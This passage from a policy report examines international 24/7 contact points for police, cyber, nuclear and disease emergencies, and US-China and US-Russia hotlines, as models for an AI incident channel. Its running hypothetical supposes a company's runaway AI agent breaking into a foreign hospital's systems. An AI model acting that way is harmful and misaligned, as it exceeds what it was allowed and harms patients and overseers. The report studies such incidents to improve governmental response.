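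States varied widely in how often they used Article 26, which allows them to volunteer information to each other. Germany said it sent or received such information daily, and the United States "all the time". Switzerland sent five to ten items a week but received about one a month. France, Japan, the Netherlands and eight other states used the provision rarely or never, or had no experience of it. Turkey considered it useful when lives were at risk. The committee concluded that the provision was underused, though some states were sharing information under other agreements. The legal right to volunteer information was evidently not enough to make governments do it. Germany and Switzerland had presumably made it part of somebody's normal work.

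These findings are old. The Council of Europe's *Assessing the implementation of the Budapest Convention* lists four rounds of reviews by the committee, and only the round that produced the 2014 report covered Article 35. A follow-up on legal assistance came in 2017. The network has grown and trained a great deal since then, and some of the faults may have gone, but no later review of the same kind has confirmed this.

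### The G7 network and the UN newcomer

The G7 (then the G8) set up a 24/7 network for high-tech crime in 1998, and the drafters of Article 35 built on it when they created the Budapest network, according to the 2024 edition of Eurojust's guide. The US Department of Justice manages the G7 network, which had 101 members by October 2024. Like the Budapest network, it is meant to preserve data that investigators need.

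This network would make a good comparison because its members do similar work without a dedicated treaty. If they saved data as quickly as the Budapest contacts do, the treaty would look less important. But the summary of the department's presentation at the Council of Europe meeting includes no request counts or reply times. Interpol, the international police organisation, runs a third 24/7 network. Participants recommended that countries in several networks give the work to the same staff, which would address part of Vanuatu's complaint about having too many channels for the same few officials.

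China, India and Russia are not on the Council of Europe's list of members of the Budapest network. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which has its own 24/7 network, could eventually reach states outside the Budapest network. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. According to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, it will enter into force only after 40 states become parties.

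Ratification of the UN Cybercrime Convention has been slow. Azerbaijan ratified on 15 April 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, and Viet Nam followed two days later. Viet Nam was among the first three countries to ratify, according to VOV World's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification of Cybercrime Convention with UN*.

The Dutch government's treaty database showed no entry into force for either country on 1 September, and no signature by the United States. India, Kuwait, Norway and San Marino signed on 25 September, but a signature alone doesn't count towards the 40.

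The UN police network therefore has no operating record. If the treaty enters into force without the United States, it will also leave out the country where many leading AI companies are based.

### Technical teams and the attack in Tonga

A CERT that contacts a foreign counterpart typically wants indicators of compromise, an explanation of some malicious code or extra help. The requesting CERT usually has no power to compel companies in the other country to act. Its counterpart helps because that is its job, or because it expects help in return.

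Tonga's cabinet set up a national CERT in 2016, one of the first in the Pacific. The team has since worked with incident responders from neighbouring states in a regional network, sharing information and getting to know them.

Tonga's delegate at the United Nations meeting said that help came quickly after the 2025 attack on the country's health system because of established relationships. Ideally, the delegate said, such relationships are built before a crisis, used during it and deepened afterwards.

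This case comes closest, of all those in these networks, to the invented hospital. It supports the common-sense view that a call goes better when the people on it already know each other. But Tonga did not say how many hours "rapid" meant, who called whom or what the partners did when they arrived. Tonga also belongs to the Budapest network, so it had more than one route to foreign help.

The case can't show what would have happened to a country that had a listed contact point but no friendly partners. Tonga's partners also had good reason to help, whereas a government whose own company had caused the damage might worry about liability and embarrassment.

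Vanuatu offered a plausible account of how such relationships form in the Pacific. It said that governments there exchange facts and offers of help within hours of a cyclone, and that it hopes to extend this habit to cyber incidents. If this is right, Tonga's good fortune may owe as much to cooperation after storms as to cyber diplomacy, and a region without regular shared emergencies would have to practise cooperating in some other way.

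The EU has gone further in giving technical ties a legal basis. Under its main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, the national teams belong to the CSIRTs network ("CSIRT" is another name for a CERT). Through it, they share technical information and can help each other with cross-border incidents.

A separate body, EU-CyCLONe, connects the national authorities that manage large cyber crises. Its members assess the wider consequences of an incident and support political decisions. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides the secretariat for both bodies.

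The division makes sense because people who can read a log can seldom advise a minister on whether to close a port. Unlike any voluntary list, the directive also requires states to inform other affected member states without undue delay when a significant incident crosses a border. But A's authorities can only pass on what they know, and if the AI company has told them nothing, B's hospital will probably be the first to notice the incident.

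There seem to be no public figures on requests or reply times for either EU network to compare with the French police numbers. The EU rehearses its crisis arrangements, but participants in an exercise expect the call, so a real incident at a weekend would be a harder test.

Police and technical networks also overlap little. Only three of the Budapest contact points are in cybersecurity bodies. At the 2024 meeting, Grenada, which has had a CERT since 2019, asked other members what part such a team should play in a criminal investigation. The hospital would need both the police and the CERT, but the CERT might disconnect an infected server that the police want left untouched. B's police and CERT could settle this beforehand with little effort, and no foreign contact can do it for them.

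### Why are the police desks so busy?

The most-used networks may owe their use to handling frequent, narrow requests and having legal powers behind them. Preservation requests are a good example, whereas messages through the OSCE or UN lists are rare, may be about almost anything and oblige nobody to act. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this explanation than for others.

The evidence best supports giving contact points narrow tasks. The same two countries, under the same treaty, can often agree quickly to preserve a company's records and then take six to 24 months to transfer them. A preservation request leaves the receiving official with little to decide and reveals nothing to the other country, while a disclosure request raises questions of privacy, translation and the definition of the crime. Nobody has published typical times for preservation requests, so the claim that they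 are quick rests on statements from members such as France and Chile.

Legal powers also matter, because a contact point that cannot order anyone to preserve data can do little for foreign counterparts who ask for help. A Council of Europe project voiced concern about the limited role of the contact point at Georgia's interior ministry, and noted that Georgia lacked legislation implementing several of the Convention's provisions, including those on preserving data.

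Police avoid formal legal assistance whenever they can, even though it has the strongest powers behind it, so stronger powers don't always lead to more use. Use probably depends on whether the person who takes the call can finish the task without waiting for a ministry or a court.

Frequency is the weakest part of the explanation because it is nearly circular: it comes close to saying that networks are busy because they are used often. Computer crime happens every day, so police regularly have reasons to call each other, while governments seldom need to ask whether another state has just attacked them. The French contact point gets most of its practice from routine work. A diplomatic contact that handles two messages a year has to get it from exercises, but may still be worth having for a single important message.

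The Budapest network has other advantages that could account for some of its success. It has had decades to mature, and membership carries a treaty obligation. By December 2008, 22 of its 23 parties had set up contacts, according to a Council of Europe paper. It also has a secretariat that circulates updated lists, trains new members and runs exercises. More than 100 delegates from 72 countries attended the annual meeting in October 2025. Countries also cooperate more easily on ordinary crime than on suspected state attacks, and neither China nor Russia has ever been a member of the network.

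Tonga's case does not fit the explanation at all. The health system needed broad help with a rare emergency, and in its account it credits relationships and does not mention legal orders. This suggests that the explanation applies to obtaining evidence but is of little use for understanding how damage is repaired. A state can hardly force foreign engineers to come and help with repairs in the way it can force a company to keep its logs.

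Better figures might change this assessment. The Council of Europe describes its network as "very much used" and its cooperation as "efficient, in real time and successful", but it runs the network. France's numbers are self-reported and cover a single year, and nobody seems to have published totals for the whole network. The OSCE, OAS and G7 networks might be busier than they look from outside. They could make this fairly easy to check by each publishing how many requests its members sent, how long the first reply took and how many requests were fulfilled.

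The preservation request is the part most worth copying for AI incidents. In the hospital case, it would give A's duty officer something definite to do on Saturday night, before anyone knows whether the cause was a criminal, a spy or a faulty agent. The officer would need a named contact at the company and the authority to tell them to keep the logs. Finding the agent and switching it off would require much more from both the officer and the company, and none of these networks has shown that it can do this overnight.

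## What do nuclear and health contact points show about speed and candour?

International law obliges states to warn others about dangerous nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and to keep a contact point open at all hours. The UN cyber directory and the OSCE list impose no such duty. The nuclear and health systems are also much older than the UN directory and publish some of their test results, so they give a fair idea of how well a roster can work when the law supports it. In exercises in the Western Pacific, nearly all health contacts answer email, but only about two in three answer the phone. In 2024, fewer than half of the world's nuclear contact points confirmed a test message. Real warnings are often delayed because another ministry has to approve them, and some are never sent.

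Suppose that in the hospital case A never calls B. A's duty officer may not know about the incident because the company has not reported its runaway agent. The officer may know but need a minister's permission to tell B. Or the minister may have decided to keep quiet. B cannot tell which of these happened, and each needs a different remedy. Stricter reporting rules for companies would help in the first case, and a law that lets the officer speak without permission would help in the second. Neither would do much in the third, where the government prefers silence.

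### The nuclear duty to notify

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, states adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident*, which entered into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's overview, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, reports 136 parties, made up of 132 states and four international organisations.

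The convention applies to accidents that may send enough radioactive material across a border to affect safety in another state. The state where the accident happens must immediately notify countries that may be harmed, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and then send them details. The duty falls on the state even when a private company runs the plant.

The convention sets no deadline in hours, but it requires the contact points, including the IAEA's own, to be available continuously. A state that has sent details must answer an affected country's further questions promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable". The state can give the details in confidence, which restricts how recipients may use them.

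Under a similar rule for AI, A would have to call B before anyone at the hospital noticed a problem, and then answer B's questions. But A would also judge whether the incident was serious enough to report.

The contact points exchange messages through a restricted IAEA website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies. An official posts a notification once and the other contact points can read it, so nobody has to look up telephone numbers during an emergency. They can use email or fax instead of the website.

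The IAEA also learns of events from sources other than these postings. In its nuclear safety review for 2025, it counted 178 events in the previous year that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities and activities. It learned of them from national authorities, earthquake alerts and the media.

### Fewer than half confirmed the test message

The IAEA tests these arrangements in exercises called ConvEx, which have three levels. The simplest level checks whether contact points receive and confirm a message. The middle level rehearses particular tasks, such as asking for assistance, and the highest simulates a severe accident from beginning to end.

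According to the IAEA, 42 per cent of emergency contact points confirmed a test message in its 2024 communication tests, down from 51 per cent in 2023. When the Budapest Convention's police contacts were tested, more than 90 per cent of the parties answered within a day. The two figures are not strictly comparable. The IAEA counts contact points rather than countries, and one country may have several, so a country where one contact point replies and two do not would lower the figure even though a warning would get through. The IAEA's tests may also have allowed less time.

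Even with these allowances, 42 per cent is a poor result for a system backed by a treaty. A likely reason is lack of practice, since a nuclear contact point in a country without reactors may go years without receiving a message that concerns it. But missing one would be serious, because such a country has to learn of an accident from a neighbour.

The IAEA also reports that participation in most of its lower- and middle-level exercises remains high. States may find it easier to take part in a scheduled exercise than to answer a routine message, and the agency shares its schedules in advance to encourage attendance.

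The largest exercises take place every three to five years. The latest, on 24 and 25 June 2025, simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant. The exercise lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and ten international organisations, according to the IAEA (2025). Participants had to make decisions, exchange information and inform the public as the simulated release unfolded. Organisers had also planned to include cybersecurity problems and closer work with neighbouring Bulgaria and Moldova.

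An exercise of this length tests things that an email cannot, such as whether a night shift hands over properly to a day shift.

Treaty duties have also had limited effect on the work that follows a notification. A companion convention on assistance obliges its parties, within their capabilities, to tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could send to another country in an emergency. By the end of 2024, only 43 of the 129 states parties had registered any in the IAEA's assistance network. Some of the others may have nothing suitable to offer. But the same review found that, in their self-assessments, states rated staffing for response organisations among the requirements they had done least to meet.

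### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. No state had given notice of a release. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* reports that the IAEA's emergency centre formally asked the European monitoring networks for their measurements so that it could analyse them and recommend protective action if necessary.

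The readings ranged from 0.8 microbecquerels to 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, a factor of about 180,000, and the stations had sampled over widely differing periods. It would have been hard to conclude much from any one reading alone.

The combined measurements pointed to a plant that reprocesses spent fuel. A damaged reactor would normally release a mixture of radioactive substances, but this cloud contained ruthenium-106 and only traces of the isotope ruthenium-103. The ratio of the two also indicates roughly how long the fuel has been out of a reactor. Ruthenium-103 loses half its radioactivity every 39 days, while ruthenium-106 takes just over a year, so fuel that has been out for a long time contains almost no ruthenium-103.

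Atmospheric models traced the cloud to the southern Urals, the site of Russia's large Mayak nuclear complex. Researchers estimated the release at 250 terabecquerels, or 250 trillion radioactive decays a second. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* called the release probably the largest accidental one from civilian reprocessing. When that paper appeared, no country had taken responsibility, and Russian authorities had repeatedly denied that Mayak was involved.

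If the modelling is right, Russia's contact point may at first have sent no notification because the plant's operators had failed to notice the release or to tell the government about it. That explanation became much weaker once half of Europe had published measurements. A lack of permission to speak could also explain the contact point's early silence, but hardly the public denials by senior institutions. The case therefore points more to deliberate silence than to either of the other causes, though only if the cloud did come from Russia, and the evidence for that is circumstantial.

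A government could also argue that it had no legal duty to report. The convention covers releases that could matter for radiological safety in another state, and this cloud was thin by the time it reached foreign monitors. The argument would be self-serving but not absurd. AI incidents leave even more room for such arguments, because engineers and ministers already disagree about which incidents are serious.

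The detectors never led to an admission, but they gave other governments much of what a notification would have contained: roughly where and when the release happened, how large it was, and whether people needed protection. The IAEA got cooperation by asking for measurements, which laboratories readily share, whereas asking a government whether it caused the problem invites a denial.

### Two 24-hour clocks for disease

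The International Health Regulations, last rewritten in full in 2005, bind 196 countries. Each country must have a National Focal Point, an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at all times. By 2012 all but one had set one up (Hardiman, 2012, *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*). Countries must also confirm their contact details every year.

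A focal point sends urgent messages to WHO, answers WHO's questions, and passes WHO's advice to the relevant people at home. Once a country has assessed an event as a possible international emergency, it has 24 hours to notify WHO. If WHO hears of an event from another source, it can ask the country to verify the report, and the country then has 24 hours to give a first reply or at least acknowledge the request. The health rules thus require the one-line acknowledgement that users of the UN cyber directory lack.

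Annex 2 of the regulations helps officials decide which events to notify. A few diseases, such as smallpox and a new type of human influenza, always require notification. Such a list could be a model for AI incidents. For most other events, officials answer four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the country must notify.

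The design is quite clever, because answering yes to two of the four questions is enough to require notification, even if nobody yet knows what the disease is. But the notification clock starts only when the assessment is finished. A country can therefore formally meet the deadline even if an outbreak spreads for weeks before a laboratory identifies it, or an official takes a long time over the questions.

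### What the focal points say about themselves

For *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021) invited all 196 focal points to complete a 56-question online survey in October and November 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Representatives of 121 replied, 16 of them only in part. WHO commissioned the research, and one of its staff worked on it. The researchers promised respondents anonymity. Focal points that answer surveys are probably also more responsive to WHO than average.

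Of the respondents who answered, 96 per cent said they had the expertise to discuss an event with WHO, and the same share knew how to reach their WHO contact. Nearly three-quarters sometimes or often communicated directly with focal points in other countries, even though the regulations were built mainly around messages to WHO. This is encouraging for a roster.

They had more trouble with their own governments. More than 35 per cent needed clearance from officials in other ministries or agencies before they could notify WHO. Only 55 per cent thought most or all of their colleagues elsewhere in government knew how and when to involve them. Over 10 per cent had no system to ensure WHO could reach them at all times, although the regulations require it.

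In the survey, 69 per cent of respondents said a notification usually took 24 to 48 hours once the focal point had determined that an event was notifiable, and 28 per cent said 48 to 72 hours. The first group presumably includes any who always notified at exactly the 24-hour legal limit, but at least 28 per cent reported that they usually missed it. The true delays are probably longer, since people tend to flatter themselves in surveys and the question left out the time before the determination.

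The respondents also rated the reasons that affected how promptly they notified. The two most common, each at 53 per cent, were concern about what WHO would do with the information, such as passing it to other countries, and uncertainty about how to report an event. This uncertainty seems inconsistent with the confidence they expressed elsewhere, though they may have known whom to email but not what to write. Lack of authority and political challenges each mattered to 41 per cent. Damage to the country's image was a factor for 40 per cent, and damage to tourism or trade for 33 per cent. Weak surveillance, which leaves a focal point with nothing to report, mattered to 31 per cent.

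All three causes of silence appear in these answers. The evidence is strongest for the need for permission, because respondents described an actual procedure. Deliberate silence is harder to measure with a survey, because a government that hides an outbreak is unlikely to admit it in one and may not tell its own focal point. Only 5 per cent of respondents said they had ever decided against notifying WHO of a potential emergency, and most of their explanations were innocent, for example that an outbreak was purely local, though one respondent wrote "maybe fear of its impact".

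These problems were known before 2019. Packer and colleagues cite an official review from 2011, which found that focal points were "not yet a timely source of initial, early information". Later reviews, including one after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, again found that many lacked authority and resources. In January 2021 the committee reviewing the response to COVID-19 said that limited authority and status often delayed notification. Governments could have corrected this fault with a domestic law or a ministerial order but left it in place for ten years, perhaps because some of them found it useful.

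### Email works better than the telephone

WHO's Western Pacific office has observed what officials do in a yearly exercise, whereas surveys record what they think they would do. The office's region includes China, Australia and many small island states. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) analyses the 16 exercises held between 2008 and 2024. All three researchers work for the office that runs the exercises.

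On average, the organisers reached 99 per cent of the participating focal points by email but only 64 per cent by telephone. In 2016, when the scenario was an outbreak of a novel coronavirus, they reached 8 of 28 by telephone. In 2024 they reached 21 of 35. These figures use a generous definition, which counts a contact as reached even if the registered details were wrong and the organisers had to use others that the country had supplied. Telephone contact matters more than email in an urgent case outside office hours, such as when B's official calls A on a Saturday night about a pharmacy system.

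A focal point that can be reached may still fail to notify WHO. All 35 participants in the 2024 exercise answered email and joined a video call, but only 20 notified WHO of the simulated outbreak of Oropouche, an insect-borne virus. More than 90 per cent had done so in each of the previous two years, and the average over all the exercises that measured it was 80 per cent. A simulated outbreak does not threaten tourism, so the other 15 probably did not stay silent deliberately. Confusion about the procedure or the disease seems more plausible.

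The 2023 exercise is the most instructive for AI because its scenario was a radiological event, which few health officials know much about. Thirty of the 33 participants notified WHO, but only 17 contacted another part of their own government, and 14 supplied information for the website where WHO shares events with other countries. An AI incident would be just as unfamiliar to most of the officials handling it. A contact point might well send the first message on time but not know whom to ask for the information it needs for a follow-up.

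These percentages exclude countries that did not take part. On average, 78 per cent of those invited did. In 2019 only 14 of 37 took part, and at least five were absent because they were dealing with another emergency, measles outbreaks.

### Two days in January 2020

On 31 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, a city in central China, published a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases, and WHO's office in the country saw it. By WHO's account, it asked the Chinese authorities on 1 January 2020 to verify the reports and received information from them on 3 January. China therefore missed the 24-hour deadline for a first reply, unless it sent a bare acknowledgement in between.

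A Chinese authority had already put the news on its website, so ignorance cannot explain these two days. It might explain some of the time before 31 December, when doctors and officials in Wuhan may have known things that the focal point in Beijing did not. During the two days, the focal point may have been waiting for clearance over a public holiday, or the government may have wanted time to decide what to say. The dates fit both explanations. Many focal points need permission, so a ministry can withhold it for a while for political reasons and make the delay look administrative.

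The request still had some value. WHO could put a specific question to a specific office, and it got a substantive answer in about two days. The ruthenium case never produced such an answer. It probably helped that the disease cases were already public in China, because a government reveals little by confirming its own announcement.

The delay also mattered less than the content of the reply. A reply on 2 January would have given WHO one more day with the little that China was prepared to share. A time limit cannot make a reply more informative, since a contact can meet a 24-hour deadline with one vague sentence. The limit is still worth having, because when a deadline is missed, the other side knows early that it should try another route.

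### A second office in each country

WHO's members approved amendments to the regulations in June 2024, which have been in force since September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, and require each country to name a National IHR Authority to coordinate work under the regulations across the whole government. The duty to have a focal point is unchanged, and Goddard and colleagues note that the two may be the same office.

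The new authority could help with clearance. Focal points mostly sit in health ministries and struggle to get other departments' attention, whereas a more senior body could settle in advance who may approve a message at night. But the authority could also make clearance harder by adding another office that has to agree. Goddard and colleagues recommend written procedures that separate the two roles, and regular tests of those procedures. Judging by the survey, a more direct remedy would have been to let focal points notify without asking anyone, but the amendments do not themselves give them that right.

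Designers of an AI roster could avoid the problem by letting the duty officer send a short factual notice without political approval, and requiring approval only for anything that explains or admits fault. Governments may resist even this, because the first notice is often the one that embarrasses them.

### Who would detect an AI incident from outside?

Radioactive clouds are unusually easy to detect because they cross borders, they carry traces of their origin, and many countries already have instruments running. By 2024, 51 countries regularly shared radiation readings through an IAEA system. Disease outbreaks are harder to detect, but doctors, journalists and laboratories notice clusters of sick people, and WHO is entitled to act on their reports.

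Outsiders have much less evidence of an AI incident than of a nuclear release. The hospital in B can record when the traffic came and which data centre it came from, but it cannot see what instructions the agent had received, whether other copies are still running, or whether the company knows. Those facts stay inside the company, whereas ruthenium escaped from a reprocessing plant and could be detected outside it.

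Outside detection can also fail completely. Services Australia apparently learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email, at least four weeks after the company's security team had documented it. During those weeks, an American contact point would have had nothing to pass on unless OpenAI had told it. A duty between states would not have shortened that delay, though a duty on the company might have.

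When outsiders do notice something, their evidence helps most where officials are silent because they lack permission to report. A duty officer in A who has only a suspicion must persuade a minister that there is something to report. With B's traffic records, the officer can say that the other side already knows, which makes staying quiet much harder to justify. Evidence can also correct ignorance, since it gives the officer a time and a network address to put to the company. It achieves less against a government determined to deny everything, as the ruthenium measurements showed, but the victim at least learns enough to protect itself.

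## Do contact lines work between rival states?

Contact lines between rivals have sometimes carried a useful warning or reassurance, but only when both governments wanted to talk. Washington and Moscow have used theirs in several crises since 1963. Beijing did not answer American calls in 1999 and 2001, and a second line, between the two militaries, stayed silent in 2022 and 2023. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By late November neither government had announced that the channel was working.

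If A and B in the hospital case are rivals, B may get through to A and still not know whether to believe what A tells it. A's officials will wonder whether B is trying to save its pharmacy system or find out what A's models can do.

### The cyber links between Washington and Moscow

In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on three links for cyber incidents. Their computer emergency response teams were to exchange technical data, such as samples of malicious code that seemed to come from the other country's territory. For formal questions about serious incidents, the governments would use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have exchanged arms control notices since the late 1980s. One center is in the US State Department and the other is in Russia's defence ministry, and both have staff on duty at all hours. The third link, a telephone line for crises, connected the White House's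 cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

This design was sensible because a technician with a suspicious file did not have to go through a president's adviser, and the nuclear centres already had secure equipment and a night shift.

The United States used the nuclear centres for a cyber matter on 31 October 2016, eight days before its presidential election. According to a Washington Post investigation published in June 2017, American officials told Russia that they had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia against American election systems, and warned that such meddling was unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt of the message the next day but replied to the accusation only after the election, with a denial.

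The Russians acknowledged the message faster than many friendly governments acknowledge a ping test. It is much less clear whether the message changed anything. President Obama said that December that the United States had seen no further tampering with the election process, but he credited a warning he had given Vladimir Putin in person in September. Emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman kept appearing online until the vote.

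The episode is also weak evidence of how such a link would work in an accident. The American message accused the Russian state of acting on purpose, and governments usually deny such accusations, true or not. A question about a fault neither side wanted might have received a better answer, but there seems to be no public record of anyone asking one over these links.

### Two lines to Beijing

The United States and China opened a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and added a telephone link between their militaries in 2008, as Ruhl notes in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), an article on the national security website Lawfare.

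The older line failed early. Karson and Koh report that China did not answer American calls after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The Belgrade case is more worrying for AI because Washington said the bombing was a mistake and wanted to explain it. A government would want to do roughly the same if one of its companies' AI agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's computer systems.

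The military line has a different fault. Setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice, which is longer than OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread. An official who asked for a call on Saturday night would have to wait until Monday night to speak to a counterpart.

The line then stayed unused when Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023. China never formally suspended the line, but it cancelled several other military talks in retaliation for Pelosi's visit. Karson and Koh argue that the cancellations made the line effectively unusable, because using it would have contradicted the displeasure China was signalling.

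There is one reported success. In late 2020, American defence officials learned that the Chinese military was worried about a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, reportedly used the military line to tell his Chinese counterpart that the United States would not attack without warning. Ruhl cites this as a case where a hotline appears to have eased tensions.

In these cases, the Chinese side was willing to talk when it was afraid, but not when it was angry. A handful of cases can't establish a rule, and outsiders know little about any of them, but the pattern makes sense. If it holds for AI, Beijing would probably answer if an AI agent from an American data centre had got into a Chinese power grid. It would have less reason to answer if a Chinese agent had got into an American grid, especially during a dispute.

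### Why Moscow answered

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war and shown how slow ordinary diplomacy was. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that his embassy had to hand its telegrams to a messenger and hope he went straight to the Western Union office. According to Ruhl, leaders used the hotline in several crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

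One exchange during the Six-Day War of 1967 comes close to what an AI contact point would have to do. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and a US aircraft carrier launched planes towards it. Soviet commanders could easily have misread this as America entering the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the planes were going and why. The message was short and factual, and the nearby Soviet fleet could check much of it by watching the planes.

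The Washington–Moscow hotline had two advantages that the lines to Beijing lacked. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both superpowers shortly before they set it up, and its operators have stayed in practice by testing it every hour.

The comparison is a little unfair to China, though. Most crisis communications are classified, as Ruhl points out, and nobody can know what would have happened without a hotline. Governments also choose what to make public. A president's memoirs are likely to mention a call that calmed a crisis, and a government whose call went unanswered has reason to complain publicly. The two relationships may therefore have differed less than the public record suggests.

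### The naval talks that came back

The United States and China have done better with scheduled meetings. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, officers from both sides meet to discuss how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. In 2026 they met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May and in Shanghai in the third week of November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. They reviewed how well each side had followed the agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027.

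In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use these consultations as their model for AI. They conclude that the United States and China can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in it.

That is a fair reading, but China cancelled the maritime meetings, along with others, in August 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024. They are durable in that both militaries returned to them. A twenty-month gap does limited harm to a forum for reviewing the previous year's encounters, but a channel for urgent warnings is useless while it is shut. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also mentions no collision or misunderstanding that the talks have prevented.

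Still, the officers know each other. A separate working group on crisis communication between the two militaries held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Military contacts were, if anything, more active than civilian contacts on AI in the autumn of 2026.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, following an understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The current effort began in May 2026. Donald Trump visited Beijing that month, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post reported. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of discussing a "protocol" to prevent non-state groups from obtaining powerful models. According to Karson and Koh, he expected those discussions to start within four to eight weeks.

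The first round seems to have taken place later than that, in September. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue debuts"), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Both are their countries' chief trade negotiators, and the AI talks took place alongside trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive but gave few other details.

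American officials made public their plan for a contact line for AI incidents on 20 September, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington. The introduction to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the summit had not produced a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is three sentences long. The first two set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and promise another exchange "by November 2026". The third says that the countries "also agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks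 "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

China published its own list of eight outcomes the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The Chinese wording is almost the same, except that it uses the term AI and has "in" November for the next exchange.

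The choice between "AI incident" and "superintelligence incident" could matter if someone later wanted to avoid a notification. An ordinary fraud-detection system that fails and freezes a country's card payments is an AI incident but hardly a superintelligence incident. The difference in wording is probably harmless, because the White House appears to use both terms for the same thing, and a one-sentence definition in the eventual procedures would remove the ambiguity.

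On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing AI. He said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the new dialogue and similar arrangements, but he did not present the dialogue as the main forum for AI. Xinhua's Japanese service reported his remarks in *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

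The next public news came on 10 November, when Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he said the countries had begun a dialogue and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said the two governments were creating the incident channel, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an account of the official text by the Azerbaijani agency Report.

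In Report's version of the speech, Bessent also says that each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents connected with its own models. That is a narrow arrangement. In the hospital case, A would notify B, although B notices the problem first and has the more urgent need to call. The arrangement would also leave out an incident in which a Chinese group misuses an American model that it has downloaded, unless both sides agree on whose model that is. Bessent was giving a speech and may not have listed every use.

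Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside an Asia-Pacific summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The Chinese account mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

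UDN reported that the next AI dialogue would be on 27 November and said the teams had been settling the agenda and participants in person and online. No other outlet seems to have reported the date. As of late November, there was no public sign that the meeting had taken place or that the channel was carrying messages.

Neither government has said what kind of incident would require or permit a call, which offices would staff the two ends, or how quickly they would have to answer. It isn't known whether the channel will be a telephone line, a secure message system or a pair of email addresses.

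### How researchers would build it

The most detailed public proposals come from IAPS. Karson Elmgren and Koh wrote one after the May summit, and Godek and Elmgren later wrote another. Because Elmgren co-wrote both, the agreement between them is not independent support.

Karson and Koh want only two parties on the contact line, the United States and China, because they lead in advanced AI and every extra member would bring its own agenda. A roster of many states would have to manage those differing agendas. Karson and Koh would limit messages to technical facts about incidents and exclude questions of blame, intelligence and general AI policy. Such messages should also need less clearance.

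They also want both sides to exchange routine messages when nothing is wrong, which would give an AI channel the regular practice that the police networks get from preservation requests.

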